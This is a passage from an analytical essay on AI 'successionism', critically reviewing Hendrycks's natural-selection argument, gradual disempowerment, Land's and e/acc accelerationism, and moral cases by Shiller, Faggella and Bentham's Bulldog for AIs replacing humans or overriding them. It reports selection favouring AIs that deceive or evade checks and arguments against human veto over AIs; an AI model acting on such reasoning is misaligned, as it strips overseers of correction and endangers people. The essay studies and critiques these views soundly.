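Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety foresees much the same competition as Barnett and colleagues, but he wants people to counteract it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection works on anything that meets three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new ones from old ones and copy the ones that succeed.

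If one company tells its agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have more options. They will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy them. Managers who have seen months of faultless work will stop checking it. Hendrycks calls the traits that spread this way selfish, meaning that they help an AI propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything.

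He supports the comparison with biology by citing the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next and contains no reference to genes. It is usually written as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, such as how readily an AI deceives people, and w is fitness, the number of copies or successors the AI leaves. A bar marks an average. The first term is positive when AIs that deceive more readily leave more successors. The second term covers changes in the trait between an AI and its successors, including changes that engineers make on purpose.

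The equation also points to a weakness in the argument. Lewontin's conditions are enough for selection to act on AIs, but they do not determine which traits it will favour or whether it will outweigh what engineers do. Dogs have met the same conditions for thousands of years, and breeders have made them tame. If customers and regulators reliably rejected deceptive AIs, selection would favour honest ones. Hendrycks replies that an AI can also spread by only appearing useful, and that competition weakens safety measures. His conclusion is therefore a forecast about markets and armies, and he presents it as conditional, writing that unprecedented global coordination could "thwart natural selection". His remedies include carefully designing the agents' motivations, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023)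 repeats the central claim that AIs will be fitter than humans, and presents it as an unfortunate truth.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a similar outcome could arise without any AI seeking power. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People fund that spending by doing useful work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and companies and governments lose much of their reason to keep them content. Anyone who insists on keeping humans in charge falls behind rivals who do not. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and humanity may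 die out.

This supplies the mechanism missing from Sutton's fourth step: people hand over power a little at a time because each transfer benefits them. It also casts doubt on Moravec's pensions, which relied on human voters to tax the robot companies. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state living on AI profits would no longer depend on its citizens and so would have little reason to listen to them, just as states that live on oil revenue often neglect their voters. Human voters might therefore soon lose their influence.

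*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a long chip shortage could interrupt it, but the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe needs only incremental improvements, so an interruption might delay the outcome without preventing it. They suggest mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems can own, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the profit it costs. Countries would also have to coordinate on the rules. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. This is close to Sutton's first step, although Kulveit and colleagues regard the result as a catastrophe.

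Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes. His reasons for thinking positively about it, including the idea that AIs might be humanity's offspring, are separate from the four steps. Patel accepted all four steps but remained worried. He said that even if we count AIs as our descendants, the Nazis were human too, and nobody should be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that people have limited control over the future and should not feel entitled to it. He also wanted any change to be voluntary, but his first step makes that hard to guarantee, because if no authority can stop succession, it is unclear who could protect the people who refuse it.

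In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit writes that such arguments often move from claiming that some form of succession may happen, and may even be desirable, to claiming that whatever form arrives by default will be good. He lists the Mechanize essay among narratives of inevitability and warns that every genocidal ideology has claimed to know the course of history. That is a reason for suspicion, but a forecast about technology can be right no matter who else has made similar claims.

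A forecast that AI succession cannot be prevented can help bring it about. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. A developer who believes this has less reason to hold back, and so have competitors who see that developer going ahead.

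## The accelerationist argument

Some accelerationists accept or welcome the end of human dominance as part of faster technological development. The philosopher Nick Land describes capitalism as a process that uses people only for as long as it needs them. Some supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022, use physics to argue that people should help intelligence outgrow biology. The investor Marc Andreessen also wants faster development but expects humans to stay in charge. Aeon's *The No-Human Future* mentions another group called accelerationists, whose aim is unrelated to AI: they want to destroy society and build a white ethnostate.

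### Capital as a runaway process

Land taught philosophy in the 1990s at the University of Warwick, where he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students, artists and philosophers. In a 1994 talk, "Meltdown", he said that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". Few people understood him at the time, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker report that the website Kritik Bakış reposted. He left academia after a breakdown in 1998, reappeared in Shanghai, and later became a leading writer of the anti-democratic online right.

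In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) bases his argument on the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. With positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land thinks capitalism works this way because commerce and industry make each other grow. In his view, the loop runs increasingly by itself as it tightens, and it has no purpose beyond further growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. AI matters to this argument because a machine that could work and invent would let the loop continue without humans.

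Land's idea of speeding up capitalism came from the left. In 1848 Karl Marx said he supported free trade because it would hasten the revolution, and in 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested going further into the market instead of withdrawing from it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to revive a left-wing version that would keep the technology without capitalism. Land dismisses this because he says anything that can sustain acceleration is capital by nature. But that makes his claim true by definition, since he would have to call even a socialist state capital if it built AI faster than any company.

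Positive feedback also doesn't have to continue until it has consumed everything. Bacteria in a dish multiply faster and faster until the food runs out. Land thinks nobody will interrupt the process because it leaves people less and less time to decide, so that "doing anything, at this point, would take too long". But in the spring of 2020, governments shut down much of the world economy within weeks because they thought the danger was great enough. This is evidence against Land's claim, though everyone could see that threat and governments reopened as soon as they could.

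It is unclear whether Land thinks succession would be good. He told Sobchak in an October 2025 Spectator interview, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that acceleration "isn't progress" and that optimism and pessimism don't apply to it. He also said that people can cooperate with the process but not resist it, which makes him a successionist in the weaker sense. He sounded more enthusiastic a few months later, at a party for him in San Francisco. The New Yorker reports that he was thrilled by what he had seen of the technology industry and spoke of "holy, holy, holy capitalism".

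At the same party, the musician Grimes asked Land whether machines could serve human ends or would just eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". This prediction about what people will come to believe gives no reason to think they would be right. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warns against confusing what people will believe with what is true. It notes that some chatbot personas already persuade people to give them resources, though these personas have not made much progress in moral philosophy.

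### The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), has a more optimistic tone. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its launch to a tweet in May 2022 by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The physics behind the movement appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes to Jezos. A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

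1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which here means mostly dispersed heat.
2. Life is matter arranged in this way. Living things replicate because more of them use up more free energy, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, by finding patterns that help an organism gain resources.
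4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is the intelligence that allocates resources among them.
5. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and to reach it, intelligence will have to move into something other than living tissue.
6. People should help this process along, with no special loyalty to biology.

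The notes also make an argument for free markets that does not depend on the physics. They argue that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic world, so central control will usually fail, whereas competition tries many things and keeps what works. They support this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version of the theorem, average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies. On this view, a regulator who makes companies more alike slows their improvement.

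Fisher's result is closely related to the Price equation that Hendrycks uses to warn about AI. If the trait in that equation is fitness itself, the covariance term becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. People can use the same mathematics to warn about AI or to celebrate it because fitness only measures how well something spreads, and even a computer virus can be very fit. The argument for variety may count against succession, since a single AI system that displaced humanity and all its institutions would leave much less variety than there is now.

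### What the physics shows

The first step, which cites the physicist Jeremy England, describes a tendency he calls dissipative adaptation. Heat that has escaped into the surroundings is very unlikely to come back, so a change that releases a lot of heat is hard to undo. If outside energy keeps pushing a system around, the system may pass through arrangements that happen to absorb that energy well, release it as heat, and then be unable to return to its earlier arrangement. Over time it can come to look as if something had fitted it to the energy source. How much energy a system absorbs can depend on its arrangement. A child's swing, for example, absorbs far more energy from pushes that match its rhythm.

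Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare two states, A and B, that a system could reach from the same start in the same time. With P for the probability of reaching each, their approximate result is

ln(P_A/P_B) = Δln Ω + Δln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the state, so a more disordered state is more likely. R is the probability of the reverse journey, which is higher when there are fewer barriers. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the state, divided by temperature, and Φ is a correction that grows when the amount of heat varies more between journeys. If A and B differ only in Ψ, A is e^ΔΨ times as likely as B. This is presumably the source of the notes' claim that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more energy.

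The researchers illustrate the effect with a particle in the middle of three positions in a row, with equal barriers on both sides. At first it is equally likely to jump left or right. They then make the energies of the left-hand position and its barrier oscillate together. At some points in the oscillation, the particle is much more likely to jump left than right. Jumping left at those points releases heat, while jumping right releases none, and this difference in heat exactly accounts for the difference in likelihood.

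The exponential factor depends on the other terms being equal, and they usually aren't. Perunov and colleagues say explicitly that they do not predict a path that maximises average dissipation alone, since disorder, barriers and fluctuations also affect the outcome. The heat they compare is also the heat released while a state forms, so a system could release a great deal on its way to a state and then absorb very little once there.

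*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) describes a simulation of simple chemistry by England and two colleagues in which the chemicals absorbed a lot of work on the way to their final states, but those states were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones. Marsh calls the link between dissipative adaptation and real physical systems "still somewhat controversial" and adds that a path can be more likely than its own reversal without being more likely than a different path from the same starting point. The first step of the e/acc argument therefore turns something that can happen under certain conditions into a general law.

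More dissipation does not reliably make living things work better either. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) models kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells and runs on the fuel molecule ATP. As the ATP concentration rose from 1 to 10 millimolar, the protein's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar, then fell while dissipation continued to rise. In a second model, a chemical clock kept time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. These results make it doubtful that maximising dissipation is a good guide to how a civilisation should work.

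These results describe particles in contact with surroundings at a given temperature, not minds or markets. The later steps of the e/acc argument extend them to companies and galaxies by analogy. Faster dissipation also doesn't imply greater intelligence. A forest fire turns wood into heat far faster than the animals living in the forest could, but it is not smarter than they are. The notes partly hide this problem by changing the measure of success from turning free energy into entropy to turning it into "utility", which is not a quantity in physics.

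### From what the universe favours to what people should do

Even if the physics showed that the universe favours ever larger and smarter civilisations, it would not follow that people ought to help. In a comment under the notes, one reader told a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. The woman would still want treatment even if the doctor were right about the nitrogen cycle. People can use facts about what is likely to predict what their choices will lead to, but they need some view about what is good before they can choose.

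Obeying the second law of thermodynamics is also not a reason to choose one action over another, because every action obeys it. A government that banned advanced AI would increase the entropy of the universe, and so would engineers who broke the ban.

Defenders have a better reply than the appeal to the universe's will. The notes describe life and intelligence as a "very special state of matter" that is worth maintaining, and argue that a civilisation that tries to stay as it is will eventually fail. This supplies the missing value judgement. If intelligence is worth preserving, and can survive in the long run only by spreading beyond Earth in machines, then people have a reason to build those machines. But that reason depends mainly on valuing intelligence, and physics only helps explain how to preserve it. Someone who cares about particular people, or about humanity, can accept every claim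 about energy and still want something else. Long-run survival also gives little reason to hurry, because the Sun will keep the Earth habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

Another reply in the notes is that if every earlier species had been afraid of branching into something new, humans would never have existed. This is true, but people can be glad that earlier species gave way without being obliged to do the same. Many of those species also have no living descendants.

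The successors might also have no experiences. The notes say that such "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, so there is no need to worry about creating them. This assumes, without evidence, that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence is large and complex enough. Nothing in England's equations refers to consciousness. If the assumption is wrong, the process could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing. Thermodynamics does not help to answer what would make an AI's existence valuable, which is a question for moral philosophy.

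### Verdon on the survival of humans

The notes put Beff among the movement's "post-humanists", who think that consciousness will have to move to non-biological material to reach the stars. This view does not imply that humans should die out, since people could stay on Earth while machines left it, or could become machines themselves. But the notes do not require any guarantee that humans survive, and they call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat enhancing humans as the only moral way forward.

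A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, objects to the accusation that such views mean accepting an AI that kills everyone. According to the commenter, Beff Jezos has said he doesn't expect that outcome, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value than a world with more. This reasoning supports the prediction only if the process favours whatever is valuable. It is more helpful as a statement of values, since it makes consciousness the goal rather than entropy. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone and felt nothing would be a bad outcome, but if the machines were conscious and numerous enough, the total amount of consciousness could rise while humans disappeared.

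Many people who like e/acc may never have agreed with any of this argument. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon, describes the movement as a response to "doomers" and to campaigners against economic growth, and says it aims at a cultural and technological renaissance in the West. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* presents it as a welcome continuation of older enthusiasms such as biotechnology, space travel and mind uploading. A person can want all of these things for the benefit of humans.

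### Acceleration with humans in charge

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, borrows some of Land's vocabulary but reverses his conclusion. The New Yorker reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher", and the manifesto calls for a "techno-capital upward spiral" that continues forever. Land sees humans as a temporary host for technology, but Andreessen believes people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology" and has predicted a symbiotic relationship between humans and AI (Fortune, 2023). Jones (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* that the manifesto also looks forward to a much larger human population, with 50 billion people settling other planets.

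Land and Andreessen disagree about whether growth will go on needing people. It has so far, which gives Andreessen some support, but Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment explains why that might change. Andreessen declares his belief that humans will always be masters, but he doesn't identify anything that would keep them in control of machines more capable than they are. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) takes this difficulty more seriously. It accepts that Land's arguments need an answer and looks for a moral outlook that doesn't give up human agency.

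For now, accelerationists of both kinds can support the same policies. A successionist and an admirer of Andreessen might both oppose a law that limits the training of AI models, and an outsider could not tell from their votes which one wanted humans to remain in charge. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* even lists Andreessen's line about mastery among the raw materials of successionism, because the line celebrates conquest and power. The two kinds of accelerationist would differ over what to do if an AI system stopped obeying people. Andreessen's goal would give him a reason to shut it down, whereas Land would advise moving with it.

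## The argument that AI successors would be better than us

Some people defend succession on moral grounds, without appealing to thermodynamics or inevitability. They argue that AIs could live better lives or make better decisions than humans, so anyone who cares about the future should let them take over. The philosopher Derek Shiller set out one version of this argument step by step in 2017, and a small movement now promotes similar ideas among people who build AI.

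### Faggella's worthy successor

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the reporter Sigal Samuel, describes a meeting of that movement, an invitation-only symposium that the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The symposium was about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Faggella said that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he meant the ability to have experiences and moral worth. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

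On this view, a worthy successor must have experiences of its own and must spread or enrich experience more than humans could. But comparing succession to one torch lighting another gives no reason for humanity to end, because the first torch can keep burning. A successor worth more than humans could also still treat people badly. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Faggella on a kind of AI "above man as man is above rodents", and people poison rodents and experiment on them.

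Some of the guests were transhumanists, who hope to improve humans through technology and preserve some version of humanity. Others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. One biologist hoped people would merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition.

Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her best evidence is that the symposium's guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. But the guests did not necessarily agree with successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who attended, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Samuel's wider list of powerful sympathisers mixes successionists with accelerationists. It includes Andreessen, in whose manifesto humans stay in charge, and Sam Altman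 of OpenAI, who had told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Her report shows that successionists have contacts inside the leading companies, but not how many people there agree with them.

### Shiller's argument

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller assumes that engineers will one day be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant quality that natural minds have, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that leaving out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice will be comparatively easy. He adds the moral principle that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.

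Land, energy and raw materials are limited. Shiller concludes that once artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans can, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to their successors.

He does not want anyone to be killed, coerced or stopped from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have artificial beings for company. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty. He accepts that readers who find the conclusion absurd may treat it as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

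### Whether the successors would be conscious and live well

If the successors had no experiences, nobody would enjoy the better lives that Shiller promises. He is optimistic that they would have experiences because neurons appear to control everything people do. If engineers reproduced what neurons do, the result should behave like a person, and he thinks there would be considerable pressure to accept that it also had a person's experiences. But companies do not build today's AIs by copying brains. A language model learns to continue human text, so it can describe an inner life whether or not it has one.

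This also makes it hard to test for consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, write that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. Human writing contains many discussions of reincarnation, which a model could draw on without having any experiences.

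Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that anyone could know whether an artificial mind was conscious. He replies that this doubt does not change the moral question, since better science might remove the doubt. Until then, it still affects what people should do. Suppose that a successor's life would be worth ten human lives if the successor were conscious and nothing if it were not, and that each successor replaced one human. A simple expected-value calculation would favour replacement as soon as the chance of consciousness exceeded 10%. At that point there would still be nearly a 90% chance of creating a world with nobody in it to benefit. People could avoid this gamble by waiting until they understood consciousness better, and they would lose little by waiting compared with the ages of happiness that successionists hope for.

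Even conscious successors might have bad lives. Shiller assumes that designers could choose their successors' traits, but Lavazza and Vilaça are less confident. They warn that robots which learned from a hostile environment might compete for scarce energy and become aggressive.

Another objection is that a life without weakness or struggle would lack depth. Shiller agrees that obstacles can make a life better, but answers that designers could include the ones that help. He thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. He points out that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. His reply works only if designers can control what AI successors experience. With present methods, companies can train a model to behave differently, but they have no reliable way to choose its experiences, if it has any.

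### Successors without experiences

Lavazza and Vilaça think even unconscious successors could be worth creating, but only as insurance. They believe humans have absolute intrinsic value and that humanity should try to survive. If a slow disaster such as climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely, they would want people to build humanoid robots that could preserve part of what humanity was.

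Lavazza and Vilaça model their scheme on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to imitate her sick daughter if the girl dies. A robot would learn a person's memories from stories, images, sounds and smells, and pick up their character and habits. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that such robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. But they say the robots could act morally, for instance by accepting harm for someone else's sake, and might one day restart life from its chemical ingredients.

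In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) replies that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. He concedes that prevention may fail, so some insurance is reasonable, but he doubts that unconscious robots would provide much. He suggests that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they could finish a novel in that time that no conscious being would ever read. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with nobody there to notice. He thinks the proposal makes a better case for developing conscious AI.

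Lavazza and Vilaça answered that the robots would still be worth creating, though not as a way to hasten the extinction of imperfect humans. In reply to another critic, Walter Glannon, they described unconscious successors as witnesses to what humans had done and as possible creators of new conscious life, biological or mechanical. This gives people a reason to build the robots if the robots have a fair chance of creating such life. That would be difficult on a planet that could no longer support carbon-based life, and most of the value would belong to the conscious beings who came later. The argument does not resolve Erler's doubts about robots that would merely continue human routines.

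### What people owe to future generations

Shiller's moral principle starts from a puzzle about harming people who do not yet exist. Suppose a country burns all its coal and overheats the climate. The policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so a century later the population is made up of different people than it would have been otherwise. None of them can complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that duties to the distant future must concern how well people live then, whoever they are.

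Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse-off population for a small gain, there is also a reason to choose a better-off one at a small sacrifice. He adds that most policies with distant effects bring both benefits and harms, so if only the harms counted, people would have to reject many policies that did far more good than harm.

A person can accept all this without accepting replacement. They might believe that each generation should leave the next one the means for a good life, but need not make that life as good as possible. On this view, it is wrong to wreck the climate but acceptable not to build a utopia. Shiller says that few people believe we owe little to future generations, but this more moderate view still requires a good deal of the present generation.

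Shiller compares his argument to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that, of the children they could have, parents should have the one likely to have the best life. Applied strictly, the principle might require many couples to use eggs and sperm from healthier strangers. Few people think those couples would be wrong to have their own children instead, so expected well-being is evidently not the only thing that matters when people decide who will come after them.

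### Competition for resources

If people and AIs did not compete for resources, people could create happier AIs and go on living beside them. Shiller points to the land that humans use for farming and the damage they have done to other species, and suggests that artificial beings might need far fewer resources. This is far from obvious at present, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and a single advanced AI chip can draw 700 or more. But Shiller's conclusion applies only once artificial beings use resources more efficiently, so the inefficiency of current chips is a reason to wait and does not refute his argument.

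People might also improve human lives through medicine and genetic engineering. Shiller expects this to be harder than designing new beings, because evolution did not make bodies easy to repair, and improved humans would still need food and space. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit gives a different reason to improve humanity first. He thinks people could become much wiser, both individually and together, and would then be better able to decide whether to hand anything over to AIs. This reason holds even if improved humans would never live as well as AIs.

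Shiller also considers whether humans are worth keeping for the sake of variety, as pandas and blue whales are. He answers that artificial beings could differ from each other far more than people do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. This concession makes his argument partly about how many humans there should be, and there would be less reason to keep that number small if AIs could also get energy and materials from beyond Earth.

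### Loyalty to humanity

Some people would refuse to make way for AI successors even if they believed everything Shiller says about how happy those successors would be. A father does not give up his daughter's place in the world to a happier child. He can refuse without thinking that she matters more from an impartial point of view, or that strangers should prefer her to their own children. People can feel a similar loyalty to their species. Samuel makes the related point that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

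Shiller finds such attachments understandable but compares them to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Samuel reports that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds. They are right that a natural feeling can be wrong. The desire for revenge, for example, is natural, and people are usually right to restrain it.

But racial prejudice wrongs people who already exist and have a claim to equal treatment. Humans wrong nobody in this way when they decide not to create their replacements. The charge of speciesism would be more serious if conscious AIs already existed and people mistreated them out of loyalty to humanity. Even then, fair treatment would not necessarily require humans to die out.

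Shiller's own principle leaves some room for this loyalty, because it applies only when the sacrifice required of people now is comparatively small. He considers whether the last humans would be comfortable and have company, but people who care deeply about having human descendants would lose something important even if they had both. Shiller could reply that an endless utopia would outweigh their loss, but he would then be asking them for a considerable sacrifice.

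A person can be loyal to humanity and still welcome very different descendants, if each generation wants the next change and nobody pushes the existing population aside. Samuel, who opposes the successionists, points out that humans have never been a fixed category, since even the change to a farming diet reshaped their jaws. She wants a new humanism that can explain which changes people should accept and which they should refuse.

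### A defence of humanity without partiality

People who do not care whether the future belongs to humans can still oppose replacement. Humanity's lineage has survived and adapted for billions of years, and natural selection has given humans useful traits that nobody fully understands. AI has existed for only decades, and people have done most of the work of improving it. Under a rule of thumb called the Lindy effect, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. By this rule, humans are more likely than a new kind of machine to keep intelligence going.

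A successor might be better than humans by every measure its designers used and still lack something it needed. In the first half of the twentieth century, for example, banana exporters relied heavily on one variety, the Gros Michel, because it survived shipping well. A soil fungus then ruined plantations across Latin America. An AI civilisation could have a similar hidden weakness. It might stagnate because it resisted changes to itself, or change so freely that it lost the qualities that made it worth creating. If humans were gone, they could not correct the mistake.

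Humanity's long record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because most species that have ever lived are extinct and humans have had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years. AIs could also inherit much of what people have learned. A successionist might propose testing AIs for a long time before letting them replace anyone, which would meet part of the objection. But a hidden weakness might take centuries to appear, so there would still be a reason to keep humans around.

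### AIs as children

Moravec's phrase "mind children" presents succession as a kind of inheritance. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him saying he was less alarmed than many people because he saw future machines as humanity's progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". It also quotes Sutton, who says that parents guide and teach their children without treating them as machines to control, and that the same will be true of AI. If AIs are humanity's children, letting them inherit the world may seem as normal as leaving it to the next human generation.

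But parents can leave the world to their children without humanity dying out. Having a gifted child does not oblige them to die early or disinherit their other children, and future human children would have at least as good a claim to the world as any AI. Kulveit observes that most people want their own children to inherit the future.

Parents can also let go of their children because they know roughly what human adults are like. Children normally develop affection and shame as they grow up. Developers have to train an AI to behave as if it had such feelings, and they cannot be sure what they have produced. Patel reminded Sutton that the Nazis were human too, so even if the comparison with children were exact, descent from us would not make a successor good.

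A researcher from a major AI company gave Samuel a looser version of the idea over drinks after the symposium. He said he was "okay" with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Libraries also preserve human text, but few people would say that this makes up for everyone dying.

The comparison can support creating AIs without supporting replacing humans with them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could make people's lives more meaningful. One of his reasons concerns what he calls the collective afterlife, meaning human-like lives that continue after people now alive have died. Artificial offspring could be part of that future alongside human children.

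### Handing over decisions

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Humans need not die out. They could go on having children and running their own affairs, but they would no longer have the final say on the largest questions. This is still succession, and he says in a footnote that he prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom".

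Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs would make better decisions than people, whereas Shiller's argument is about who would have the best lives. He expects AIs to become more virtuous than people because developers can aim for virtue directly, which evolution did not do. He also expects them to be far more intelligent and able to keep up with technological change that is too fast for human governments. He says that today's AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, but good manners in conversation are weak evidence of how a system would use power. He agrees that nobody should hand over control before solving alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably pursue the aims that people intend.

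He wants these AIs to reflect on ethics and revise their values, because he thinks any society that fixed its current values for ever would preserve serious mistakes. Population ethics shows how much can depend on one disputed question. Totalism measures the value of a population by adding up everyone's well-being. Critical-level theories first subtract a fixed amount for each person, so that an extra life improves the world only if it is good enough. With w for a person's well-being and c for the critical level, the two formulas are

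Totalism: V = Σw

Critical-level theory: V = Σ(w − c)

A population of a billion people with a well-being of 1 each has a value of plus one billion under totalism, but minus one billion under critical-level theory if the critical level, c, is 2. Philosophers disagree about whether a civilisation that filled galaxies with such people would be doing enormous good or enormous harm.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral theories would achieve less than a tenth of the value of following the right one. He guesses that a world without any moral plan, which he expects if humans stay in charge, would achieve less than a tenth as much as the compromise. These guesses explain why he thinks merely competent government would waste most of the future. If there are no moral facts, he would have AIs give each theory influence in proportion to how many people would accept it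 after careful reflection.

He would hand over power only to AIs that had no hidden schemes, were good at philosophy and kept revising their values for good reasons. They would also need stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question and a record of success in smaller roles, such as running a company. Their philosophical ability would be hard to test. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but he also wants AIs that sometimes reach conclusions people reject. The philosophers would have to judge whether such a conclusion was a discovery or a mistake.

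For the same reason, Bentham's Bulldog opposes letting humans overrule AIs in the long run. He compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But Carlsen's superiority is easy to check because chess has agreed rules and a clear result, which ethics lacks. He also proposes that governments could stop one company from seizing power by requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan. The AIs' agreement would be weaker evidence that the plan was morally right, since the companies train their models on much of the same text.

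Some people will object that a handoff takes away their right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already delegate decisions to representatives, and that conscious digital minds could one day vastly outnumber humans, so excluding them from politics might disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. One of his preferred routes to a handoff is to give digital minds political rights. But a human minority could not vote out a permanent AI majority the way voters can dismiss their representatives. Whoever controlled the computers might also be able to create more voters by copying digital minds.

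He offers a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This would remove much of the competition for resources on which Shiller's case for extinction depends. It would also give humans a great deal of what they want, if the AIs kept the agreement once they were too powerful for anyone to hold them to it.

### The authority to decide

Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people alive today have no moral right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later. He also thinks that choice would betray the earlier generations who struggled and sacrificed to get humanity this far. Because most people want their children to inherit the future, he expects successionists would have to rely mainly on force or trickery, and neither would make the result legitimate.

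Shiller's proposal avoids force by leaving people free to have children, so it might never lead to extinction. If even a small minority kept having children, the species would survive and its numbers could recover. Completing the replacement would require persuading every such group to stop having children, or forcing it to.

Kulveit's appeal to future people is weaker. If humans who do not yet exist have a claim to be born, AIs that do not yet exist may have a similar claim to be created, and there could be many more of them. The objection to AI successors is stronger when it concerns people already alive, most of whom have not agreed to be the last humans.

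Lavazza and Vilaça face the same problem in choosing which people to copy and which of their traits to pass on. They ask who could make such decisions without universal agreement, and suggest that machine learning might make the choice less controversial. But somebody would still have to select the data and set the algorithm's objective, and people who disagreed about the traits would probably disagree about those choices too.

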